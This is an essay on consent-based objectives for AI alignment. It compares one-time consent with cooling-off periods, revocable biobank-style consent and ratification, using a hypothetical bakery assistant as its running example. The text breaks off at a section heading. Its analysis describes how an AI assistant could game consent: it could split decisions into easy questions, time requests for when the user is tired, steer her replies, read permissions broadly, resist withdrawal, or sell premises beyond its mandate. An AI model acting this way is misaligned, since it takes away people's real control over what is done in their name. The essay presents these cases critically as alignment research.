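# Dynamic, Revocable and Retrospective Consent as Repairs for Consent-Based AI Objectives

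## What is a consent-based AI objective, and why is one-time consent not enough?

A consent-based objective permits an artificial intelligence (AI) to do, or rewards it for doing, only what the people concerned consent to. The idea is part of research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes and interests. Much of that research tries to have a machine work out what people value and then pursue it. A consent-based design is less demanding because the machine need not know what is best for a person, provided that it does nothing to her without her agreement. Medicine, research ethics, contract law and data protection already have consent rules, and people in those fields have long experience of how consent can fail.

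The simplest consent-based objective relies on one-time consent, a single agreement that a person gives before the act and never revisits. This is inadequate when the act has consequences she did not foresee, when she changes her mind, or when she agreed in a hurry or under pressure. Three possible repairs are a waiting period before the agreement takes effect, a standing right to withdraw it, and approval after the fact, once she has had time to think. Little has been written about consent as a basis for AI alignment. *Consent*, the AI Alignment Forum's topic page (JenniferRM, 2026), lists only three posts. Most of the evidence on the repairs therefore comes from human institutions.

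### What consent does, and when it counts

In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) starts with the example of a traveller who is desperate to reach the airport and asks to borrow a friend's car. Without the friend's consent, the traveller is obliged not to take it. By consenting, the friend waives the right behind that obligation and permits an act that would otherwise wrong her. The permission is *pro tanto*, meaning it removes one objection but leaves any others. If the trip is unimportant and the friend's family badly needs the car, taking it may still be wrong.

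This kind of permission is limited in scope. *The Scope of Consent* points out that a woman who lets a guest into her home does not thereby let in anyone else or permit the guest to kiss her. Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Renzo explains that on the mental state view, she need only form the right state of mind, such as inwardly waiving her claim, while on the behavioural view she must also communicate it, or at least try to. A machine observes words, clicks and gestures, so any consent-based objective that engineers can build will rely on outward signs of consent, whichever view is correct.

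For consent to be valid, bioethicists usually require capacity, information and voluntariness, each of which Eyal (2025) discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The person must be capable of making the decision. She must have the relevant information, which on a strict reading means that she understands it and on a looser one only that someone gave her a fair chance to. She must also agree voluntarily, which coercion prevents. On the definition that most philosophers accept, one person coerces another by threatening her, if she refuses, with a serious loss relative to what she has or ought to have. Bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds her judgement, although philosophers who have examined it think this happens less often than bioethicists fear. The conditions are stricter when the stakes are higher. Holding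 out an arm is enough consent for a blood draw, but risky, intimate or life-changing interventions require much fuller consent, especially when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and works unsupervised.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) applies these conditions to software agents and also requires that the party receiving consent neither mislead the person nor hold her in subjection. Singh criticizes how computing has handled consent so far. Under the doctrine of "notice and choice", a company discloses what it does with people's data and asks them to agree, and people accept whatever the terms are because they are complex and nobody will negotiate them.

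### An assistant in a bakery

Suppose Ana owns a bakery and authorizes an AI assistant to reorganize it. The assistant has access to her accounts and can sign for her. It can switch her flour supplier, which she could reverse with a phone call, or sell the premises, which she could not undo. It also talks with her every day about orders, staff and plans, and over the months these conversations change what she wants from work.

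*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts according to an objective function to change the state of its environment. The agent acts on what it perceives, which changes the environment and gives it something new to perceive. The *objective* is the standard by which outcomes count as better or worse, such as the bakery's monthly profit. A *policy* is the complete rule that connects perceptions to acts; "if the mill delivers late twice, look for another mill" would be a small part of one. A *reward* is a score for the system's behaviour, usually given in training, that adjusts the policy to make high scores more frequent. As *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes, developers of language models often derive this score from people's preferences among several responses. An *optimizer* is a system, such as a route planner, that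 selects its actions for how well they score on an objective, and it need not have feelings or desires.

If the assistant optimizes profit, and the building is worth more than the bread, it sells the building. Ana said "reorganize", and most people would doubt that this includes selling the building. According to *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents*, existing agents with vaguely defined goals have already modified their own environment to reach an objective, even when this took actions that should have been strictly out of bounds.

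### Demski's robot

In the 2019 post *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, alignment researcher Abram Demski sketched an AI that acts only with informed consent. He offered it as an alternative to ambitious value learning, in which a machine figures out what humans value and then optimizes for it. Under his rough definition, a person consents to X when she wants X and understands the consequences of the AI doing X. Here X is something like a range of plans the AI might carry out, each with its probability.

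When a buyer brings the robot home, its presence does not violate her consent, since she put it there. The robot watches her to work out what she consents to, and prominent warnings on the packaging give it good reason to think that she knows and accepts this. It does nothing else until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet. After that she can give commands, and Demski has the booklet advise her to say first that she consents to discuss what her commands mean. This allows the robot to ask her questions and warn her about results she seems not to expect. Otherwise it may not even ask what she meant, and will often fail to act without explaining why. Even with her consent to discuss commands, it may not pry into her private life, however useful the answers would be, because someone who agrees to talk about chores does not expect personal questions.

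Demski lets the robot infer consent from context, since he thinks requiring explicit consent to every movement would be so impractical that it would be nearly meaningless. A robot that knows how its owner takes her coffee can simply add the cream. But if she says yes under duress, the robot should not conclude that she consents. It should require more confidence for important matters, which in practice will often mean asking. The owner doesn't have to understand every consequence of an act to consent to it. The robot's trip to buy bananas will affect, through chains of tiny causes, which cities are hit by hurricanes years later, and she can consent to the trip without knowing any of that. But if the robot chose its steps to steer the hurricanes and cause an economic collapse, it would need her separate consent to the collapse.

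Demski prefers this objective to maximizing inferred values mainly as insurance. If value learning worked perfectly, the machine would discover that people care about their autonomy and would respect it. But if the learning goes slightly wrong, a powerful optimizer pursues the wrong thing. Requiring that people understand what they are asking for blocks many of the disasters in which they get what they asked for in a form that nobody wanted. He also thinks the requirement helps against a machine that satisfies people's preferences by first changing them, because such changes usually involve fooling someone. If the robot met a "confused golem" that hates its life without realizing it, the robot could talk with the golem about what the golem wants but would not set out to persuade it to die. The robot also would not resist being switched off unless its owner had understood and approved that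 resistance as part of a command.

Demski concedes that the proposal still faces the hard part of value learning. The robot must infer a person's wants to judge whether she consents, and her beliefs to judge whether that consent is informed. People reason badly and act against their own aims, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to both. Stuart Armstrong argues that a machine cannot learn people's biases and goals together from their behaviour without further assumptions. One commenter on Demski's post was more hopeful, suggesting that informed consent is probably a simpler notion than the whole of human values, so a system might learn it well enough to behave acceptably, if not ideally. Demski also leaves open whose consent the robot needs. Nobody can obtain the agreement of all humanity, and asking only the people an act affects helps with small acts but not with those that shape everyone's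 future. Even reorganizing the bakery would affect the bakers, who have not authorized anything.

Consent can also become hard to distinguish from inferred values because a machine can always claim that someone *would* have agreed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts such reasoning for an unconscious accident victim who would have consented to treatment had she been able. It treats other appeals to hypothetical consent as attempts to show that an arrangement is best or acceptable regardless of what people consent to. An assistant that sells Ana's premises because she would agree if she understood the figures has gone back to maximizing what it takes her values to be.

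### A limit on action or a quantity to maximize

A consent-based objective can either restrict the AI to actions people consent to or reward it for taking those actions, and these two designs lead to quite different behaviour.

Let C be the set of acts to which Ana validly consents, which always includes doing nothing, and let U(a) measure how useful act a is for the task. When consent is a constraint, the assistant chooses the act in C with the highest U(a). When consent is the quantity to be maximized, the assistant chooses the policy with the highest expected value of c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …, where each c is 1 if Ana says yes to a request and 0 if she says no.

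Consent in medicine is a constraint, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent before operating but isn't judged by how many patients consent. An AI assistant that tries to maximize how often its user, Ana, consents has reason to split one decision into fifty questions she will approve without much thought, ask the awkward ones late in the evening, and influence her to agree more easily. It may have no reason to do anything useful.

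The constraint, which Demski's robot uses, is plainly the better design, but it can have the same problem. Suppose that selling the premises scores very high on U and Ana has not agreed to it. An optimizer that can affect her answer then gains by getting her to agree, which moves the sale into C. The constraint removes the incentive to collect agreement for its own sake, but not the incentive to obtain agreement to a particular high-scoring action. Training can also erode the difference between the two designs. If developers reward a system for responses that people approve of, its policy can drift toward whatever wins approval, even if the written specification treats consent as a constraint.

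### Three ways in which a single agreement fails

*Consent and Normativity* holds that *B*'s act is impermissible before *A* validly consents to it and permissible afterward. With one-time consent, everything that follows depends on that single decision. The repairs give Ana a say before, during and after the act.

| When | What goes wrong | Repair | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Ana agrees in a hurry or under pressure | Cooling-off period: a fixed interval in which the agreement has not yet taken effect, or in which she can cancel it without penalty | She approves the sale at the end of a sixteen-hour day, and the assistant must wait two weeks before it signs |
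| During the act | She changes her mind | Revocable consent: she can withdraw at any time, which ends the permission from then on | She dislikes the new flour and tells the assistant to stop ordering it |
| After the act | It has consequences she did not foresee | Ratification: approval after the act, which counts as consent to it | A year later, knowing how things turned out, she approves or rejects what the assistant did |

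People can feel pressured to consent without being threatened. Eyal describes a physician who invites her own patient to join a study that she runs. The patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines. She has not suggested this, but many people would still doubt that his consent is voluntary because the two are so unequal. Haste and fatigue are more ordinary sources of pressure. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop with thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that asking for explicit consent at every decision would probably fail, because cookie banners have already taught people to click without reading. A cooling-off period lets someone who was tired or intimidated reconsider, but it helps less if their fear lasts as long as the relationship.

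Whether a person may change her mind depends on what she agreed to. Someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot take back her consent, but a patient or research participant can, even after agreeing repeatedly. Eyal suggests that the point of consent in medicine may be ongoing control as well as authorization. Some research biobanks extend this control through dynamic consent, which keeps participants informed and lets them change particular choices through a standing interface. In Ana's arrangement, the word "reorganize" covers both kinds of case. Selling her building is like selling the car, while having an assistant run her business day to day looks more like a course of treatment.

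Withdrawal also has to apply to everything done under the original consent. Jenkins and colleagues note that when one AI agent passes work to another, the second agent may go on acting as if the consent still held, and outside parties may already have stored the data. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) find a similar asymmetry in generative AI. A person consents to the use of her data at one moment, but she cannot withdraw that consent in the same way, because her data have already influenced the trained model and only expensive retraining would come close to removing that influence.

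Unforeseen consequences are the hardest failure to prevent, because they can occur even when consent meets every usual condition. Eyal observes that bioethicists accept a patient's consent as informed even when science has not yet discovered a drug's side effects. Some experiences are even harder to foresee because they change a person's values so deeply that she cannot grasp beforehand what they would be like. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records for audiobooks. A model trained on his recordings could later imitate him making political endorsements or delivering hate speech, and no consent form could list everything it might say. With AI agents, the unforeseen consequences often come from intermediate steps. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an assistant may give a restaurant the user's address, fail to get a table and try another restaurant, but the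 first one keeps the address.

Ratification lets the person judge the act knowing those facts, but unlike ordinary consent, it can't make the act permissible before someone performs it. An assistant that acts expecting later approval is relying on a prediction that the person will approve.

The scheme works even less well for irreversible acts. If Ana regrets the flour order, she can withdraw her consent and the deliveries stop. But once the buyer has the keys to her premises, it is too late to stop the sale by withdrawing consent, and refusing to ratify it can at most lead to compensation or a stricter mandate next time. Of the three repairs, only the waiting period could have prevented the sale.

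### When the asker controls the answer

All of this assumes that Ana's later answers are her own. Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher, doubts that this assumption is safe when one party has much more power than the other. Kumar (2024) argues in *Consent across power differentials* that the powerful party can manipulate, "even inadvertently", any indicator, requirement or metric of respect for someone's wishes.

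Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows a child very well. She can tell from experience what the child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different settings, and her own manner is part of each setting. She wants to respect the child's preferences, but if she brings out the paints, the child will ask to paint, and if she stands by the door with a coat, the child will ask to go out. Even if she offers a choice, she already knows what the child will choose for each way she could offer it. Kumar asks whether she can let the child meaningfully choose at all.

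Let r(m) be Ana's reply when the assistant presents a proposal in manner m, where m includes the wording, the timing and what came up in conversation the week before. If the assistant can predict r(m) for every m, then in choosing m it also chooses her reply. Saying nothing is also an option with a predictable result. The assistant could try to pick the manner that leaves her most free, but it would need a standard for judging how free she is, and that standard would be another indicator under its control.

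Most familiar examples of abused consent involve a powerful party with its own agenda. Kumar mentions advertising and colonisation, but sets them aside to ask what remains when the powerful party acts out of genuine love or moral commitment. He thinks a hard core of the problem remains, because power includes intelligence, speed and private knowledge as well as force, and good intentions remove none of these. Gradual effects make the problem worse. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that slight, persistent influences from AI agents may be more dangerous than overt attacks because they accumulate unnoticed. An AI could influence Ana in this way without lying to her or even recommending anything in any single conversation.

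One reader of *Consent across power differentials* proposed that the powerful party build the most accurate model it can of the weaker one, give the model equal power and negotiate with it. This helps only if the model is faithful, which depends on the powerful party that builds it. Another reader argued that consent presupposes that each person is the best judge of their own well-being, and that a superintelligence aligned to him should sometimes protect him from dangers too complex for him to understand, even without his consent. A reply objected to the paternalism in this argument. The argument is also circular, because it assumes that alignment has succeeded, while Demski wanted consent as a safeguard in case alignment partly failed. A further comment was that powerful people find it hard to avoid sycophants even when they sincerely try, because a rule against seeming sycophantic only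 gives the sycophant one more condition to satisfy.

Kumar has no complete answer. He suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the differences in power, and he doubts that anyone can remove them entirely. But he rejects the one-time model outright, because a single round of information and agreement leaves a person no room to seek recourse, change her mind or realize what she could not have anticipated. This supports all three repairs, each of which asks Ana again later. A cooling-off period might give her two weeks and ratification a year, but the assistant talks with her every day during that time.

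## How does revocable consent work in biobanks, and what can withdrawal undo?

Biobanks have years of experience with revocable consent. They store blood, tissue and health data for studies that may begin long after the donation. Much like Ana when she tells her assistant to reorganize the bakery, donors agree to a long series of acts that have yet to be worked out and that someone else will choose. But a biobank has little power over what its donors later want, so this experience is evidence of how well a right to withdraw works under fairly favourable conditions.

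### Agreeing to studies that nobody has planned

Medical researchers traditionally ask for specific consent, which covers one defined study. This works poorly for biobanks, whose samples may be used in many projects over decades. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, note that going back to donors for each project is slow and expensive, and that a study can lose many donors because researchers can't find them again.

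Many biobanks therefore adopted broad consent. A donor agrees once to certain kinds of research and lets the biobank and its ethics committees choose individual projects. She can still withdraw, but usually only from everything at once. Critics doubt that this consent is informed. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) reports their objection that nobody normally knows at enrolment how researchers will use the samples, which is what a donor would need to know. Broad consent can also run into legal trouble. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of LifeGene, a Swedish population biobank. Sweden's data inspectors temporarily suspended it after it had recruited many participants, because they thought its broad consent did not describe the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming rules.

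Dynamic consent was meant to solve both problems by keeping in contact with donors. The name covers two ideas, and the dispute about it is partly about which one people mean. For Kaye and colleagues, it is an online platform where donors can give broad consent, specific consent or a mixture. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, reserve the name for a stricter model in which researchers ask every donor about every new study. The platform is the better model for an AI assistant, because Ana could approve routine purchases in bulk and still require the assistant to ask her about the building.

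### From first choice to partial withdrawal

On the platform that Kaye and colleagues describe, a donor first sets her preferences. She can allow a wide range of research, ask the biobank to approach her case by case, or set different rules for different kinds of study. She also chooses how often and by what means the biobank contacts her. The software then attaches her preferences to her data in machine-readable form, called a "sticky policy", so a laboratory that later receives the data also receives her terms.

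When researchers propose a new project, the software picks out the donors whose preferences allow it and contacts those who want to decide for themselves. A donor who agreed to cancer research might learn of a study that also needs her medical records. She can accept it, refuse it or ask for more information. She can also log in unprompted and change an earlier choice, and the change should take effect at once.

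She can do this without leaving the biobank. She might stop companies from using her data but still let universities use them, or pause all contact during an illness. Kaye and colleagues suggest that donors who can object to one kind of research will be less likely to withdraw altogether, which would also benefit the biobank.

The biobank still sets the consent options, which affects what donors choose. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* reviews studies from Baylor College of Medicine in Texas in which the number of options offered influenced participants' decisions. A granular consent form can therefore give donors more control while also steering them a little.

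### The CHRIS study

The longest detailed record of dynamic consent comes from the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study. It recruited 13,393 adults in the Val Venosta, a rural valley in northern Italy, between 2011 and 2018 to investigate how genes, environment and lifestyle contribute to chronic disease. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti et al., 2022) describes it as the first population-based biobank cohort to have used dynamic consent from the start.

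The team made this choice because a 2003 Italian privacy code required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies, but repeating the whole procedure each time would have cost too much. They also hoped that regular contact would build trust and keep people in the study. Participants consent broadly to research on cardiovascular, neurological, metabolic and cancer-related health, and quite specifically to the rules on access, sharing and oversight. The team then uses newsletters, a website and public meetings to tell them what the study is doing.

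Each participant answered the questions on a screen at the study centre. If a participant said no to a question that required a yes, an assistant explained why a yes was required, and anyone who still refused could not take part. Participants could later change their other answers through a password-protected page or by telephone.

| Choice | Can the participant change it? | Answers at enrolment | Changes, 2011–2018 |
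|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and blood sampling; family trees; research purpose; no financial benefit | No, "yes" is a condition of taking part | All yes | None possible |
| Data processing, data storage, biobanking | Only by withdrawing from the study | All or almost all yes | Not among the reported changes |
| Sharing coded data with research partners | Yes | 99.69% yes | 5 |
| Sharing coded data through scientific databases | Yes | 98.58% yes | 4 |
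| Contact about news and further studies | Yes | 99.66% yes | 2 |
| Samples and data after death or incapacity | Yes | 86.45% available for research, 8.67% anonymized, 4.88% destroyed | 8 |
| Learning of relevant individual findings | Yes | Not reported | 14 |

Only 22 people, roughly one in 600, changed any of their answers, and some changed more than one. They did so between one day and 2,069 days (more than five and a half years) after consenting, with a median of 18 days. At least half of them therefore reconsidered long before the study itself could have changed much. They seem more likely to have had second thoughts about a form than to have changed their values over the years.

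The number may be low because participants had settled views and rarely needed the right to change their choices. They live in a small community, they had watched an explanatory film and spoken to staff who knew the local dialect, and nearly all of them were content to share their data. Alternatively, participants may have forgotten about the right or thought it wasn't worth the trouble of logging in. If only 1% of participants had come to want something different, that would be about 134 people, six times as many as changed a choice. The count also stops in 2018, when recruitment ended, so those who joined last had little time to reconsider.

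Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows and shares more data, and they warn against assuming that people who agreed to sharing at the start will always agree. They also report that participants in a 2014 survey valued being able to change their choices. Without that option, some might not have joined or might have dropped out later. This is plausible, but the team was assessing its own study and had no comparison group without dynamic consent.

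The study's researchers have also gone back to participants on their own initiative. When they began planning research that selected people by their genes, they consulted participants and replaced a general question about individual results with one that distinguishes four types of result. During the pandemic, they contacted more than four thousand people about a new COVID-19 study with its own online consent form. Changes that researchers initiate do not depend on participants remembering their rights.

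### Do donors change their minds without saying so?

The number of recorded changes cannot settle which reading is right, because it includes only people who both changed their minds and acted on it. Researchers can find the others only by asking participants again. Mascalzoni and colleagues cite a survey that asked 1,164 participants in a large DNA biobank whether relatives should have access to a donor's samples after the donor's death. The survey compared their answers with those they gave when they joined. Forty percent gave a different answer, and 94% of those had at first restricted access but were now comfortable with wider access.

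This is good evidence that a choice on file may no longer match what a donor would say today. It doesn't show that 40% of CHRIS participants had changed their minds, since access for relatives is a different matter from sharing with researchers, and people can answer a survey differently from a consent form without changing their minds. Most of these donors had become more permissive, so a biobank that relied on their old answers would have been too cautious. The mistake would be far worse if Ana became less willing to sell her premises and the assistant relied on her old answer.

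An Australian trial came closer to testing whether people use the right when something happens that might prompt them to. In *Evaluation of CTRL*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) offered an online consent platform to people in a study that sought genetic diagnoses for 600 patients with heart conditions. Ninety-one registered. About 80% would let not-for-profit organizations use their data, but only 45% would let commercial ones. Of the users whose visits the team could track, 78% logged in for a single session, and nobody came back to change a choice in more than two years. Fifty-eight people had asked for a message whenever the study shared their information for new research. The team sent such messages to 50 of them, and none logged in afterwards.

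Perhaps these people were satisfied with what they read. The platform was also an optional addition to the study's main consent procedure, and those who registered may have been unusually engaged. Still, Haas and colleagues conclude that participants "only rarely make changes" and ask how much money should go to such platforms if hardly anyone uses them. On a more recent Australian platform, 75% of the participants who agreed to receive a link logged on, according to *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*. That is encouraging about access, but it doesn't show that participants would return to revise their choices years later.

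People say they want much more control over their consent than their use of these platforms suggests. *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks* surveyed about 5,000 people and found that 39% wanted a hypothetical biobank to ask them about each new project, while only 17.7% wanted it to ask once. Respondents in *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* (Muller, van Thiel and colleagues, 2023) also favoured being able to manage their consent over time. People can value a right they never use. For example, someone may agree to something only because she knows she can withdraw.

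Together, these findings make silence weak evidence of continuing consent. If Ana said nothing to an assistant for a year, her silence would show that she had not withdrawn, but not whether she still agreed.

### What the critics object to

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, asked whether there is anything wrong with passive participation. They concluded that broad consent remains a good ethical solution for long-running biobanks, although it could borrow better methods of communication from the dynamic model. They feared that dynamic consent would make the ethical review of projects a matter for individuals and encourage the therapeutic misconception, in which participants mistake research for care that will benefit them personally. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2013) added that, under dynamic consent, researchers could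 come and go while hundreds of thousands of donors remained "ethical gate-keepers" for life.

Kaye and colleagues replied that nobody has to take on this job. A donor can give broad consent through the platform, turn off updates and become more involved later if she wishes, which is also their answer to worries about consent fatigue. Mascalzoni and colleagues say that critics misunderstand how the model works in practice, since CHRIS participants make their choices within limits already set by the study's governance. This reply succeeds, but it makes the difference between dynamic and broad consent much smaller. CHRIS participants do not decide which scientific projects go ahead. They give broad consent and can adjust a set of preferences, which is closer to what Steinsbekk and colleagues recommended than the models' names suggest.

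Bruns and Winkler object to the stricter model on principle. If the aim is to inform donors, they argue, a biobank using broad consent can tell them about every study, and anyone who dislikes a study can withdraw. If the aim is to give donors control, more choices do not automatically mean more autonomy. They imagine a donor named Melvin who lets researchers use his data for study A but refuses study B. He may have acted on a whim, pressed the wrong button or been swayed by an unconscious bias against the woman who leads study B. They say that respecting his autonomy does not require researchers to honour every such choice merely because he made it.

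On Bruns and Winkler's view, Melvin's reasons matter to others even though the data are his, because biases in medical research are a public problem and consent gives people authority only over their own affairs. Their argument has less force at the bakery, where Ana's accounts and premises are her own affairs. If her refusals counted only when they were well considered, someone would also have to judge how well she had considered them, and the assistant would be the obvious candidate. It is safer to let her stop the assistant for a bad reason or none. A careless approval needs more scrutiny than a careless refusal, because it exposes her to acts she may be unable to reverse.

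### What withdrawal cannot reach

The right to withdraw from research was originally a right to stop an experiment. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues trace its history in *The evolution of withdrawal* (2014). The Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, let participants end an experiment once continuing seemed impossible to them. The later Declaration of Helsinki let them withdraw at any time without reprisal. A 2003 UNESCO declaration said that researchers should handle the genetic data and samples of participants who withdrew according to those participants' wishes. International guidelines for epidemiology issued in 2009 were somewhat weaker. They required researchers to stop collecting new data about anyone who withdrew, but let them keep the data they already held if they had clearly said at the outset that they would.

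They retreated because leaving a biobank differs from leaving an experiment, where the intervention ends when the volunteer leaves. By the time a donor withdraws from a biobank, her data may already be part of a published average from which nobody can isolate her contribution, and copies may be in laboratories that the biobank cannot trace or control. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawal can only prevent future use of material the biobank has already collected.

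Biobanks differ slightly in what withdrawal undoes. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes data and destroys samples, but states that withdrawal "will not have retroactive effect", so ongoing projects keep what they have. UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. "No further contact" ends communication, but the biobank goes on using the donor's data and collecting new information from her medical records. "No further access" also stops it from collecting that new information. Under "no further use", the biobank makes her data unavailable for new research and destroys her samples. Even then, it warns that it may not find every remnant of a sample it has sent out and cannot remove her information from analyses already done.

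European data protection law makes a similar distinction between past and future. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person may withdraw her consent to the processing of her personal data at any time. Whoever asks for her consent must first tell her about this right, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing based on that consent. If an accounting firm analysed Ana's finances with her permission in March and she withdraws it in June, the March analysis remains lawful. The rule protects people who relied on her consent in good faith, but it does not reverse the effects of what they did.

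The change of flour supplier is the easiest of the assistant's acts to stop, since withdrawing permission ends the deliveries. But Ana must still pay for the flour she has used, and the new mill still knows what she buys. Withdrawal also doesn't restore her arrangement with the old mill. She has to place a new order, which the mill may refuse if it has promised its capacity to someone else.

The premises are a harder case because a sale proceeds in steps. While the assistant is getting a valuation, Ana can stop it with almost no harm done. After it has advertised the building, she can still take the advertisement down, but her staff may already have begun looking for other jobs. Once it has signed a contract, the buyer has rights too. HUNT defends its limit on withdrawal partly on the grounds that the limit gives its research partners a reliable framework, and the buyer could make much the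 same argument. A right to withdraw "at any time" therefore lets Ana undo much more in the first week than in the tenth.

The change in her own wishes is the hardest to undo. She can end her daily conversations with the assistant, but she can't take back their effect on her, and she may not be able to tell which of her present wishes they produced. She is like a donor whose data can no longer be separated from a larger dataset, but her position is harder because she will use these altered wishes to decide whether to withdraw. If she has come to think that life would be easier without a bakery, she will see no reason to stop the sale.

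### A consent record for an AI assistant

A consent-based objective can still use much of the biobank model. It needs a record of what Ana has permitted, and rules for when to ask her again and what happens when she withdraws.

Let Rₜ be the permissions in force at time t. Each entry lists a kind of act, its purpose, its limits and the date Ana agreed to it. For example, an entry might read, "may change flour supplier to reduce costs, provided that the flour is organic and the contract can be cancelled monthly; agreed 3 March." C, the set of acts to which she validly consents, now changes over time. The assistant estimates C with Cₜ, which contains doing nothing and every act covered by an entry in Rₜ. Cₜ is only an estimate because Ana may have agreed to an entry in a hurry or without understanding it. The assistant chooses the act in Cₜ with the highest usefulness, U(a).

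Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, recommend something similar for AI systems that model a particular person and act in her name. They say each permission should be tied to a purpose, and the person should be able to inspect and revoke it. In their example, an AI double that drafts a designer's emails should not start accepting contracts without separate authorization. The same limit would keep Ana's assistant from treating "reorganize" as permission to sell.

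*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* raises the question of how far a new use must differ from the original one before researchers need to ask again, and who decides. An assistant that could settle this for itself could avoid asking by reading every entry broadly. Ana could reduce the problem by listing acts that always require her fresh approval, such as selling property, dismissing staff or signing anything for longer than a year. The assistant should also ask again when the facts change. If the mill she approved doubles its prices, her old approval hardly covers the new terms, even though the supplier is the same.

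The biobank evidence supports a further trigger, the passage of time. In the CTRL trial, nobody replied to the notices, and the permissions stayed in force. That would be acceptable for flour, but the entry for anything serious should expire on a set date unless Ana renews it. She would be interrupted more often, and useful work would stop more often because she was on holiday.

If Ana withdraws entry p at time w, Rₜ no longer contains p for any t from w onwards, and the assistant may not begin any act that only p allowed. What it did under p before w remains authorized, as under the GDPR. She can withdraw one entry and leave the others in force. UK Biobank's withdrawal levels would need some changes, because "no further contact" would leave the assistant free to run the bakery without telling her anything. It would make more sense to let her withdraw permission separately for talking to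 her, reading her accounts and acting for her.

Unfinished acts are more difficult. HUNT lets ongoing projects keep their material, which is reasonable for a research study with a protocol and an end date. But the same exception could let the assistant carry on after Ana withdraws consent, since it could describe the whole reorganization of the bakery as one ongoing project. Stopping immediately can also do damage. If the assistant has cancelled one mill and not yet ordered from the next, Ana runs out of flour. She should therefore approve in advance a short list of steps for winding things down, such as restoring the last standing order, and the assistant should stop everything else.

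Withdrawal must also reach any other agents the assistant has passed work to. The sticky policies of Kaye and colleagues would help here, because a permission that travels with a task can require the receiving agent to check the current record before each step. But the check works only if that agent performs it, and a supplier that has already copied Ana's details can ignore it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

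A biobank donor relies on other people to oversee how her samples are used. Melham and colleagues describe consent to biobanking as, in effect, "consent to a regime of governance". Ethics committees review requests for access, other scientists assess the projects, and funders have to approve them. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* describes arrangements under which an ethics board must approve every study that uses stored samples, even when the donor has actively consented. These reviews continue even if a CHRIS participant never opens a newsletter. Ana has no such committee. When she stops paying attention, her old permissions are the only limit left on the assistant, and the assistant itself may be interpreting them.

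Unused rights therefore matter more in her case. It may be harmless that only 22 of 13,393 people changed a choice in a study that others supervise. If users of an AI agent changed their choices at a similar rate, almost all of them would be relying on whatever they had clicked at the start.

The other difference between a biobank and the assistant is their purpose. Biobanks do want people to stay. Mascalzoni and colleagues say they expected regular contact to help with retention, and Prinsen's (2024) *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes participants who reward good researchers by continuing and punish bad ones by leaving. But a biobank's purpose is research, and its staff do not choose each message for its effect on whether a particular donor withdraws. CHRIS adapts its communication to participants' language and to how and how often they want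 to be contacted. An assistant that earns reward only while Ana's permission lasts has an incentive to prevent her from withdrawing, and it could adapt every conversation to that end.

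## When does a cooling-off period make consent more reliable?

A cooling-off period gives Ana time to change her mind before a sale becomes final, through either a delay or a right to cancel. With a delay, Ana approves the sale today, but the assistant may not sign for fourteen days. With a right to cancel, the assistant signs today, and Ana has fourteen days to undo the contract without penalty. In the consent record, the permission to sell joins Rₜ on day 14 if there is a delay, and on day 0 if there is a right to cancel, in which case she can remove it without penalty for fourteen days.

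In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) recounts that in 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before taking a security interest in someone's home. A conference committee replaced this requirement with a right to cancel within three days of signing, but did not explain the change in its report.

In both forms, the sale goes ahead if Ana says nothing. A stricter delay would require her to approve again at the end, so the sale would not go ahead if she said nothing. The National Consumer Law Center proposed a similar rule for door-to-door sales, under which the contract would bind the customer only after she sent a notice of approval.

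### What has to happen while she waits

Waiting improves a decision only if something relevant changes in the meantime. Consumer Affairs Victoria, an Australian state regulator, cites high-pressure selling, short-sighted or emotional decisions, and lack of information as the reasons for its cooling-off periods. Waiting can help with these because a passing emotion fades, new information arrives, or the person can consult others. Each benefit depends on a condition that lawmakers usually assume is met.

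A cooling-off period can help only if the emotion that led to consent fades before the period ends and nothing revives it in the meantime. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, two economists whom Sovern quotes, say that cooling-off works if buyers return to their normal view of risk and are "no longer exposed to the aggressive sales techniques". Two weeks should be long enough for Ana to recover from a sixteen-hour day, but may do little if she agreed out of a fear of debt that has troubled her for a year.

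A cooling-off period makes consent more reliable only if new information reaches the person deciding during the wait. Sellers often keep the goods until the period ends, so the customer learns nothing more about their quality. Even a customer who has the goods can't judge in three days how long they will last. Ana could get a second valuation within two weeks, but she would not find out what her life is like without a bakery.

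The people Ana consults must be available, understand the decision and be independent of whoever wants her consent. One congressman thought three days was enough because a husband and wife could talk the contract over in that time. Ana might ask her accountant, but his advice would be worth less if he relied on figures the assistant had prepared.

### Rights to cancel that hardly anyone uses

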